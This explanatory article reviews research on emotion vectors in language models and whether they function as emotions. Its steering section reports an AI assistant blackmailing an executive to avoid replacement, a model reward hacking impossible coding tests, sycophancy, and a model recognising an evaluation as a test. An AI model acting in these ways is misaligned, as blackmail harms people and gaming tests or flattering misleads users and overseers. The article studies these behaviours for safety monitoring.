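Each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion, even in documents that had not been used to build the vectors. Vocabulary alone could explain this, so Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning. In another, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured the vectors' activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The measurements generally matched the intended emotions. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve prompts, probably because the model was about to answer sympathetically.

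But a word like "eviction" tends to occur in unhappy text, even when no one names a feeling. A stricter test changes only a number. In one prompt, the user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As Sofroniew and colleagues increased the stated dose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading showed no clear difference between the two doses in early layers, but it was higher for the larger dose in later layers.

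This is the study's best evidence for the representation claim. The user expresses no fear, so the vector can't just be reflecting the message's tone. The two prompts differ by a single digit, so to produce different activations the model has to combine the number with the drug's name and what it has learned about overdoses.

The researchers also looked at more than 6,000 transcripts from evaluations of the model. The "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attached contract but there was no attachment. The "desperate" vector became active in a coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. Because the researchers selected transcripts with high readings, these examples show what such readings can look like, but not how often a vector is active when nothing in the context explains it.

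An emotion vector's average over a passage is more trustworthy than a peak at a single token. When Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over ordinary text, 90 of the 171 peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". In some documents a placeholder like "NAME_1" had replaced a person's name, and the peak often fell on the digit. Random directions peaked on these kinds of tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme readings. The passages around the emotion vectors' peaks usually did fit the emotion.

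### The geometry and its replications

Psychologists often describe emotions using two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. Joy and serenity are both pleasant, but joy is higher in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors and compared them with people's ratings of 45 of the emotion words. The first component correlated with valence ratings at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at r = 0.66. Vectors for similar emotions also grouped together, such as joy with excitement and sadness with grief.

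Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which assigns vectors to pieces of text, might show a similar structure in the stories or even in the emotion words themselves. Hollowell tested a version of this idea by applying the method to Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors looked up for each token before any layer runs, and found much of the structure already there. For example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Valence was partly present, but arousal was mostly absent.

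*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) is a smaller replication using two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and nine stories per emotion. The table shows the best result for each model across layers and sets of stories.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
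| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence replicates well, but arousal is less reliable than it appears in the table. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, and even with all 171 emotions the arousal axis became stable only in the later layers. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues got their higher values from stories that Gemma wrote, but with stories that Apertus wrote, neither model's value exceeded 0.21.

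The depth at which valence appears also varies between models. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through Claude. In Apertus, the valence axis emerged only in the second half, but in Gemma-4-E4B it was strongest before the middle and then weakened. A reading taken two-thirds of the way through Gemma-4-E4B would therefore be well past the layers where the axis is strongest.

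The geometry helps check that the method worked, but it adds little evidence that the model uses these representations. A system could arrange emotion words correctly just by learning which words occur in similar text.

### Steering the model's preferences

To test for influence, Sofroniew and colleagues first looked at which activities the model chooses. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and if one option is rated $d$ points above another, the probability of choosing it is

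$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. These scores correlated with emotion vector readings taken while the model processed each activity, at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for "hostile".

The researchers then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the model had initially chosen an activity over an unsteered one half the time, a 212-point rise would increase that to about 77% of the time, and a 303-point fall would reduce it to about 15%.

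Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the predictions from the earlier readings. This makes it unlikely that steering was just a large disruption to the model, because disruption alone wouldn't raise scores for some emotions and lower them for others in the predicted pattern. The readings predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, which shows that a label can be readable in layers where changing it does little.

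How steering changed the scores is less clear. The preference experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half as long as an average residual-stream vector. In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people. Steered towards "blissful" at strength 0.3, the model called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. So in the preference experiment, the model may have chosen some activities more often because steering made it misinterpret them.

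The more pleasant an emotion was, the more strongly its readings correlated with preference (r = 0.76). A general "pleasant" label might also explain most of the result, rather than labels for specific emotions.

### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company will soon replace Alex and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone. They first ran six variations of the prompt fifty times each. The variations that led to more blackmail generally had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even before the model began its answer. The prompts also differed in other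 ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the emotion representations caused the blackmail.

The other experiment tested for reward hacking, which means passing a task's check while violating its intent. It used seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass, including the list-summing task with the impossible time limit. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and on the list-summing task when steered at a strength of 0.05 in each direction.

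| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, moving from −0.1 to +0.1 along the "desperate" direction raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Moving the same distance along the "calm" direction lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

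These fairly small interventions had large effects. The added vector was a twentieth to a tenth as long as an average residual-stream vector, whereas the one that Che and Li criticised was about twice as long. However, the comparison with the residual stream doesn't show whether the model would ever reach such values along "desperate" on its own. The researchers also steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, while in an ordinary run the reading rises and falls. It is still unknown whether natural changes in the reading have effects this large.

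The zeros in the table suggest that the unsteered model's misbehaviour depends on something along these directions. But subtracting a fixed amount differs from ablation because it can push the "desperate" reading below its neutral level, into a range typical of relaxed text. The zeros may therefore partly reflect the presence of something like calm.

The vectors might carry the plots of the stories as well as the emotions. Many of the desperate characters break rules or harass someone, and steering might make the model do the same. Sofroniew and colleagues checked for this by asking a steered model "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation. Even at strength 0.5, it didn't invent events from the stories, and it usually replied that it had no context. This rules out crude leakage of plots, but the "desperate" vector could still include a general association with drastic action, which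 may be part of what the word means anyway.

The written reasoning didn't always reveal the steering. In Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" example, the model worked through the list-summing task in an even, methodical tone. It then wrote a function that checks about ten entries for a regular pattern and applies the shortcut formula if they fit, which gives a wrong answer if a later entry breaks the pattern. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model reached a similar solution, but its reasoning used capitals and included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone reading only the text would have had a warning only in the second case, which is one reason Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors.

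### Anger, sadness and what counts as blackmail

Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025. The rate then declined because, at high strengths, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strong steering away from "calm" often led to the same outcome. The evaluation didn't count this as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall without the model behaving any better. Measuring all harmful actions would better test whether an emotion vector makes the model safer.

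Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence can't explain this result, though it may explain the preferences. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and in those runs the model sounded confident and showed few moral reservations. "Nervous" and "desperate" are both unpleasant emotions but seem to have opposite effects, so the specific concept matters more here than its valence.

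Each of these effects is easy to explain in human terms after the fact, since nervous people hesitate and sad people may be passive. If sadness had increased blackmail instead, one could have said that sad people feel they have nothing to lose. The results would be stronger evidence for the emotional labels if the researchers had recorded in advance what they expected each vector to do.

Steering towards "calm" isn't safe in general either, because it increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when this isn't warranted. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy, and steering away from these three emotions reduced it but made the model harsh. For example, one user claimed that their paintings predict the future and said that they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and confirmation bias,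 and suggested sealing a dated painting as a test. Steered towards "loving" at 0.1, it encouraged the belief and told the user not to fear their gift. Steered away from "loving", it made roughly the same points as the unsteered model but more bluntly. Steered away from "calm", it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

A developer who increased "calm" to prevent cheating might therefore make the model worse at correcting people. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a balance between emotions, or training the model so that warmth and agreement no longer go together.

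### How far the causal results extend

The results on blackmail and reward hacking come from a few scenarios and one model, which Anthropic developed and studied. The researchers could measure blackmail only in an earlier snapshot that was less likely to recognise the test, and they can't say what steering would do in the released model if it treated the scenario as real. Steering might increase blackmail by making the model less suspicious of the scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that emotion representations are only one of many causes of such behaviour.

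The two replications show that the method finds similar representations in other models. Neither included steering, so they don't show whether those representations lead to blackmail or cheating.

Other work on open models does intervene, but mostly to change how text sounds. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang and colleagues identified individual units and attention heads that produce emotional expression and assembled them into circuits for six basic emotions. Adjusting these circuits controlled the emotion of the generated text better than prompting or steering did. The circuits show more of the mechanism than an emotion vector does, because a vector doesn't identify the parts of the model that create or use it. But a circuit that makes a sentence sound angry doesn't necessarily affect whether a model cheats on a task. The study also used only English text and didn't test whether the circuits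 persist after further training.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) shows how hard it is to change one emotional property at a time. Steering towards either positive or negative valence also raised the arousal of the model's responses, though steering towards arousal had little effect on valence. People similarly tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. A change in behaviour after valence steering could therefore be partly due to arousal.

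Choosing the strength is also difficult. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) sets it separately for each model, using the highest strength that noticeably shifts the text's valence while keeping the text coherent. This makes results easier to compare between models and limits the kind of confusion seen in the fraud example.

### How post-training changed the readings

Developers train a model like Claude in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict a huge amount of mostly human-written text, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral and emotionally charged questions to compare the model before and after post-training, again at the colon before its reply.

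The general pattern of readings was similar before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on charged ones. But readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" rose, while those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" fell. Both cheerful and hostile emotions declined, so the change was mainly towards lower arousal, with somewhat lower valence.

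The model's answers changed in a similar way. When a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met and basically perfect, the pretrained version said it was flattered, though not perfect. The post-trained version disagreed and said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the pretrained version said it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the post-trained version said there was something unsettling in the idea. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against both flattery and defensiveness may have produced this more subdued manner.

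The researchers used the same set of vectors for both versions, so the comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both. Hollowell found a similar geometry in a model that had only been pretrained, which makes the assumption more plausible, though that model belongs to a different family. Extracting new vectors from Claude's own pretrained version and comparing them with the original set would test the assumption more directly.

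The shifts on neutral questions closely resembled those on charged ones (correlation 0.90). A high "gloomy" reading in the final model may therefore reflect how the model approaches every conversation, so anyone interpreting that reading would first need to know how high it is in conversations that aren't gloomy.

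## Does a representation of an emotion do the work of an emotion?

A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A human emotion belongs to someone, lasts for a while and changes how that person thinks. Whether the "desperate" vector plays the role of desperation therefore depends on whose desperation it represents, how long the state lasts and what else it changes, as well as whether it affects behaviour.

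### What the vectors track

In most emotional conversations the reply suits the user's mood, so a reading from an emotion vector could reflect either speaker. To distinguish them, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated weakly with readings at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11), but the readings at the colon strongly predicted those during the reply (r = 0.87). The vectors followed the user's emotion during the user's message and changed when the model was about to write.

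In early layers, the readings mostly reflect individual words. Both "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it raise the emotion's vector there, and the reading for the negated version drops to nearly zero only in later layers. Later layers also carry some context forward. In one pair of prompts, a user says that things in their marriage have been really "hard" or really "good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. During the party description, early layers showed almost no difference between the prompts, while late layers kept a small one. That difference became large again at the colon, where the model had to prepare either congratulations or a more careful reply.

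The model can also reactivate an emotion vector after its activation has dropped. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another. When a later sentence referred to one of these people with a word like "her", that person's emotion vector became active again in the later layers, while activation of the other person's vector stayed low.

### Present speaker and other speaker

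If the model had a special representation for its own character's emotions, that representation should be the same whether the human or the assistant is talking. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion. They then computed separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, first on the human's turns and then on the assistant's turns, which gave four sets.

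The vectors for the assistant's emotion on its own turns were similar to those for the human's emotion on the human's turns. The vectors for each speaker's emotion during the other's turn were also similar to each other. But for any given emotion, the "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors were nearly at right angles, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. The steering experiments used the vectors from the stories, which are closer to the present-speaker set.

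A high reading on the "desperate" vector while Claude writes means something like "whoever is speaking now is desperate". In a novel, the same reading would concern a character. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the vectors are still more than role-play, because the model does its work by writing as the Assistant, so whatever shapes that character shapes what the model does. The vectors do differ from human emotions, which people normally experience from one point of view. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the model learned to write all kinds of characters before it learned to play one. They can't rule out that their method missed a representation specific to the Assistant.

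### The search for a lasting state

A model might represent mood somewhere other than in these vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to build a probe that could detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion wasn't relevant. Each dialogue began with a description of how a character felt, and the character then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The probe was a linear classifier that chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

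| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These scores come from dialogues that the researchers held out of training but generated in the same way as the training dialogues. The probe did badly on ordinary documents. Its highest readings there were very low, and the passages that produced them had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. It also scored lowest on the neutral topic, which is perhaps the closest of the five to a mood that persists while someone does other things.

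A lasting emotional state could exist even though one linear probe failed to find it. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if it does, the model either represents it non-linearly or leaves it implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. They did find a direction for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry.

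### Two functions of emotion

Persistence is only part of what psychologists expect of an emotion. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) assess Anthropic's term "functional emotions" by asking what emotions do for people, and they name two functions.

The first is to interpret situations. According to appraisal theory, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates what is happening: whether it is new, whether it matters to them, whether they can control it and who caused it. The same event can therefore frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar. For example, changing one digit of the dose in the Tylenol prompts changed the readings in a way that fits the danger.

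The second function of emotion is to reorganise processing. Fear narrows attention towards threats, speeds up decisions about them and helps people remember them. Anger makes people more ready to confront someone, and pleasant emotions broaden attention. These changes last longer than a reflex and end when the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, and that its emotion representations affect the output "in the same way that any other contextual feature influences generation".

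They support this second conclusion less well than the first. They call the evidence "mixed", but also state flatly that the model's attention does not narrow, which they did not measure. Their reason is that every pass through the network has a fixed structure. The parameters and the order of the layers are fixed, but the model computes new attention weights for each input. One kind of evidence they ask for is a change in the type and likelihood of responses, and steering produced something close to that in the blackmail and coding experiments.

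Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They point to collective fear, in which a threatened group focuses on the danger and decides faster, although no single body contains the state. If they accept that pattern in a crowd, they would presumably accept it in a transformer, so this part of the disagreement is about measurable facts.

### Does a uniform vector count against an emotion?

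Goldenberg and Gross also object that emotion vectors are too consistent. A meta-analysis by Lindquist and others, covering hundreds of brain-imaging studies, found that categories such as fear and anger don't reliably activate distinct brain regions. Later work by Satpute and others found that patterns of activity vary between people and between instances of the same emotion. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that a vector representing fear the same way every time looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear.

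Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, give some support to the premise. They found an emotion subspace, a small set of directions that together carry emotional information. It was stable across a model's layers and held for eight datasets in five languages. A concept has to be general in this way to apply to many different cases.

However, the method for computing emotion vectors would produce a single vector no matter how much the underlying activations varied. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging a thousand very different brain scans would also produce a single pattern. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to measure how much the model's activations vary around that average and compare this with the variation within one person, since all the stories went through one model. The finding about brain regions also applies poorly to emotion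 vectors, because a direction in activation space is spread over many units rather than located in one region.

The objection does show that finding a vector isn't enough. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a middle position, treating an emotion as an organised pattern of change in the space of representations rather than a label or a single vector. It argues that current models have a limited but genuine form of emotion in this sense, but that this doesn't give them an emotional character, which it analyses using Aristotle's account of dispositions.

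### Recall instead of persistence

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a state need not persist to do the work of an emotion. A brain has to maintain a state through continuing activity and chemical signals, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context. If an agent's tests failed 2,000 tokens ago, the model can retrieve that fact whenever it is relevant and activate its "desperate" vector again. Its behaviour could then look consistently desperate without any vector staying active throughout. On this view, persistence is part of how brains produce emotions rather than part of what emotions do.

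This is reasonable for a functional mapping, but it makes the claim too easy to satisfy. A model can also recall the user's name whenever it is relevant, and the name is not an emotion. Emotions differ in that they spread to matters unrelated to their cause, as when someone who is angry about a parking fine is short with a colleague. A test for this would give a model an impossible task, let it finish, and then check whether it cuts more corners on an unrelated one.

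### How to measure a change in attention

In their steering experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the effect on the model's answers and choices, not on its attention. An experiment on attention could use an agent that reads a long series of emails, one of which contains a threat. The researchers would steer towards "afraid" and record the weight $w_t$ that each attention head gives to each earlier token. They could then calculate

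$$A = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{threat}} w_t, \qquad N = \exp\Big(-\sum_t w_t \ln w_t\Big)$$

$A$ is the share of attention on the threatening email, and $N$ is the effective number of tokens that the head attends to. If a head gives four tokens a weight of 0.25 each, $N$ is 4. If the weights change to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $N$ falls to about 2.6. If fear works in the model as it does in people, it should raise $A$ and lower $N$.

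Adding a vector to the residual stream will almost certainly change attention somewhat, whatever the vector represents. If we ignore a normalisation step, adding a vector $d$ at strength $\alpha$ changes a head's query from $q$ to $q + \alpha W_Q d$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries. The query's match with each earlier token $t$ then shifts by $\alpha (W_Q d) \cdot k_t$, where $k_t$ is that token's key. A meaningless direction would have this effect too, so the experiment needs comparisons. These could follow *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which compares steering with emotion vectors against steering with random directions of the same length and directions at right angles to the emotion vectors. The paper also checks that steering raises the intended emotion in the model's answers while lowering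 five others on average. A pleasant emotion such as "joyful" would be another useful comparison, because it should broaden attention.

"Attention" in a transformer is itself a cognitive label, and many attention heads perform tasks such as matching brackets. The researchers should therefore also ask the model about details of the harmless emails. If attention has narrowed in the human sense, the model should remember the threat at least as well as before and everything else less well. Decision speed also needs a substitute measure, such as the amount of reasoning the model writes before it acts, because every token passes through the same number of layers.

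Three further steps would connect the measurements to the dispute:

1. Copy the attention weights from an unsteered run into a steered one. If the model still misbehaves as often, the change in attention was not the cause.
2. Steer during one email only, then prevent later tokens from attending to it. If the effect disappears, the model was relying on recall.
3. Repeat the measurements without steering, on natural pairs such as the safe and dangerous doses of Tylenol, in case steering produces states that the model never reaches by itself.

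A clear effect in all three would meet most of what Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

### Comparing emotion concepts in people and models

Researchers can also compare a model's concepts of emotion with people's. Brains provide no equivalent of an emotion vector, so *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compares answers to questions. It asked eight models and 72 people in the United States to imagine situations and told them which emotion they felt in each. They then rated each situation from 1 to 11 on 17 appraisal dimensions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The 270 situations covered 15 emotions, and each person rated 30 situations.

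The study represents each situation as a point in a 17-dimensional space and each emotion as a cloud of points. It measures the distance between two clouds by how far the points of one would have to move to turn it into the other. The arrangement of emotions was broadly similar for people and models, but all eight models had tighter clouds that were further apart than people's.

| Measure | People | Models |
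|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying the emotion from the ratings (1 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Accuracy in telling two emotions apart from the ratings | 76% | 94–97% |
| Effective number of dimensions needed to tell two emotions apart | 9.1 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Correlation between the dimensions respondents say matter and those that do | 0.06 | up to 0.55 |

The models also agreed with one another more than groups of people did, even when the models came from different companies. Part of the variation among people is surely noise, since each person answered 510 questions and agreement between raters was modest. But the ways a person differed from others in one half of their ratings reappeared in the other half (r = 0.66), and the result held when the researchers controlled for sampling noise.

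Naming the emotion in the question explains only some of the difference between models' ratings and people's. Without the name, models identified a different emotion 47% of the time, but their ratings still varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions than people's did. Asking a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality changed almost nothing. Giving it a personality increased the variation within each emotion, but the personalities that did this most also moved the ratings further from human ones. In the OLMo 3 family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, ratings already varied little within each emotion after pretraining. The separation between emotions grew mainly in a middle stage with a lot of reasoning text, and later assistant training had little effect on the variation or the separation.

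This evidence supports the complaint about uniformity without depending on brain scans. However, it concerns models' reports about imagined situations, so it doesn't show that Claude's activations are equally uniform when a real task goes wrong.

### Taking jealousy apart

Researchers can also use appraisals to split a model's representation of a single emotion into parts. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) studies the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them. Psychologists trace this jealousy to appraisals of superiority (the other person did better) and relevance (the activity matters to one's self-image).

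Shou and Guan extracted a direction for each factor from pairs of short texts. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. As a placebo, they extracted a direction for whether an event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday. They removed the overlap between the three directions, then tested them on new stories in eight open models.

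Readings for superiority and relevance together predicted the jealousy reading well, while the day of the week, used as a placebo, had a weight near zero. In later layers, relevance gained weight compared with superiority. Steering along either factor moved the models' jealousy ratings in the expected direction, while steering along the placebo did little.

Shou and Guan interpret superiority as the trigger for jealousy and relevance as a multiplier, as in people. They cite an experiment by Takahashi and others, in which envy ratings rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when someone did better in an unimportant area and to 4.0 in an important one. But their own equation for the model has the form

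$$J \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \beta_R R$$

which adds relevance and doesn't multiply anything by it. Under this equation, relevance raises jealousy by the same amount even if nobody did better. A multiplier needs a term containing $S \times R$. The labels for the test stories do have one: Shou and Guan assigned a jealousy of 5 if both factors were present, 2 for superiority alone and 1 otherwise, which is the same as $1 + S + 3SR$. So when the models' readings agree with these labels, this shows that the models follow the theory that the researchers used to write them. Ratings from people would be a more independent check.

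The study shows that an emotion concept in a model can have parts that make psychological sense. But the models only judged how much jealousy a situation involves. None of them was itself in a situation with a rival, so the study gives no evidence that a model acts out of jealousy.

### Replacing the emotion words

If emotion words suggest too much, researchers could describe the same states in terms of appraisals. "Desperate" might become "unpleasant, important, hard to control and nearly out of time". Researchers could test each part separately, for example by extending the deadline and checking whether the measured time pressure falls. But appraisals describe only how the model interprets a situation, so they would leave out the state's later effects. Psychologists also disagree about which dimensions to include, and a monitor would need a probe for each dimension.

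*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emotion words and appraisals don't explain very much, because explaining an activation by calling it guilt is circular and an appraisal such as unpleasantness is no more basic than guilt. It proposes using semantic primes instead, which are about 65 simple meanings, such as "want", "know", "do" and "bad", that some linguists believe can define every other word. In these terms, guilt is roughly "I did something bad; I feel bad because of this", together with not wanting it to be so.

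The study looked for primes in each model using sentence pairs such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". Thirty of the 32 primes were readable in all four models tested. The study tested steering only in the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters. Steering along a direction based on primes changed the emotion about three times as much as steering along the best appraisal direction.

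Primes would give researchers one small vocabulary for emotions and everything else, but the study found that adding up the directions for the primes doesn't reproduce the direction for an emotion, because meaning also depends on grammar. "Someone did something bad to me; I feel bad because of this" uses much the same primes as the definition of guilt but describes something closer to resentment. A set of probes for the separate primes could confuse the two. The definition of guilt also contains "I feel bad", which seems as much about emotion as "unpleasant" is.

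A more radical option is to name a state after what it does in the model. When Sofroniew and colleagues examined transcripts from Claude's training, the "panicked" vector was active when an interface got stuck or when a document listed 21 customers but gave the total as 20. The "hysterical" vector was active when the model kept rechecking its answer to a word-counting task after declaring it final. "Contradictory input" and "repeated checking" would describe these cases without implying that the model was upset. The model also cheated in an even tone while it was steered with the "desperate" vector, and "pursuing a goal under tight constraints" describes that behavior better than "desperate" does.

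But the "desperate" vector also responds to a user who has just received an eviction notice, and a name taken from coding tasks would hide this. Researchers using such a name would also lose psychology's guidance about what other behavior to look for, such as whether a model that cheats on tests under pressure also threatens people. To choose between the vocabularies, researchers could have people use each one to predict what an unfamiliar vector will do in a new task, then test the predictions by steering with that vector.

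## Checks against reading too much into a label

Complaints about mental words in AI are much older than language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He argued that a programmer who names the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that it carries out any part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage as Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, later quoted it.

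If we rename the "desperate" vector G0034, its reading still rises as attempts at a task fail, and steering with it still makes the model cheat more. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the five next tokens the vector most favours when it acts directly on the model's output are "desperate", "desper", "urgent", "bankrupt" and "urg", and renaming the vector doesn't change that either. But the name G0034 gives us no reason to expect that reassurance would lower the reading, or that the state would outlast the task, so anyone who believes either of these has to test it.

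The comparison with McDermott's programmers is a little unfair, because they named a loop for what they hoped it would do, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues named each vector for the stories they computed it from. The label "desperate" accurately identifies the stories behind its vector, and it becomes wishful only when a reader takes it as a description of the model.

### From a signal to a state

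Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain scans. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. But *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala doesn't show that someone is afraid. Inferring a mental state from brain activity in this way is called reverse inference.

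Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence such an inference provides. For a state $S$ and a signal $R$,

$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R \mid S)\,P(S) + P(R \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

A probe might read high in 80% of the moments when a state is present and in 20% of the moments when it is absent. If the state is present 10% of the time, then 100 of every 1,000 moments contain it, and 80 of those give a high reading. The other 900 moments give 180 high readings. The state is therefore present in 80 of the 260 moments with a high reading, or about 31%.

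The high reading has tripled the probability that the state is present, but the state is still more likely to be absent. Making the probe more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every true case, the probability would be only 36%. If the probe instead read high in 2% of the moments when the state is absent, rather than 20%, the probability would rise to 82%. Poldrack therefore stresses how often a region is active overall, because activity in a region that many mental processes activate is weak evidence for any one of them. He estimated these rates from BrainMap, a database of brain-imaging results, to test whether activity in Broca's area shows that someone is using language.

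*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the starting probability also depends on the task. If the state is present half the time in a task, a high reading from the original probe means an 80% chance that the state is present, rather than 31%. The same arithmetic determines how often a safety alarm is wrong.

For a language model, $P(R \mid S)$ is the hardest part to estimate, because a researcher needs cases in which she knows, without using the probe, that the state is present. She can know that a passage is about a desperate person, or that the model went on to cheat. But nobody has an independent way to tell when a model is itself desperate, so she can't yet use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is. She has to choose a state she can check separately, which will usually be a more modest one.

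*When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that some reverse inferences are valid, and that neuroscientists who took Poldrack's criticism to rule them all out were too pessimistic. It accepts that researchers were wrong to infer cognitive conflict from activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a popular inference until others showed that effort without conflict activates the region too. Poldrack (2008) recommended using reverse inference mainly to suggest further experiments. A rising "desperate" reading can be used this way, because it suggests a steering experiment to test directly whether the representation influences the model's behavior.

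### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

One way to check a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

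"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checking whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a researcher could easily mislabel one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong doesn't start without it.

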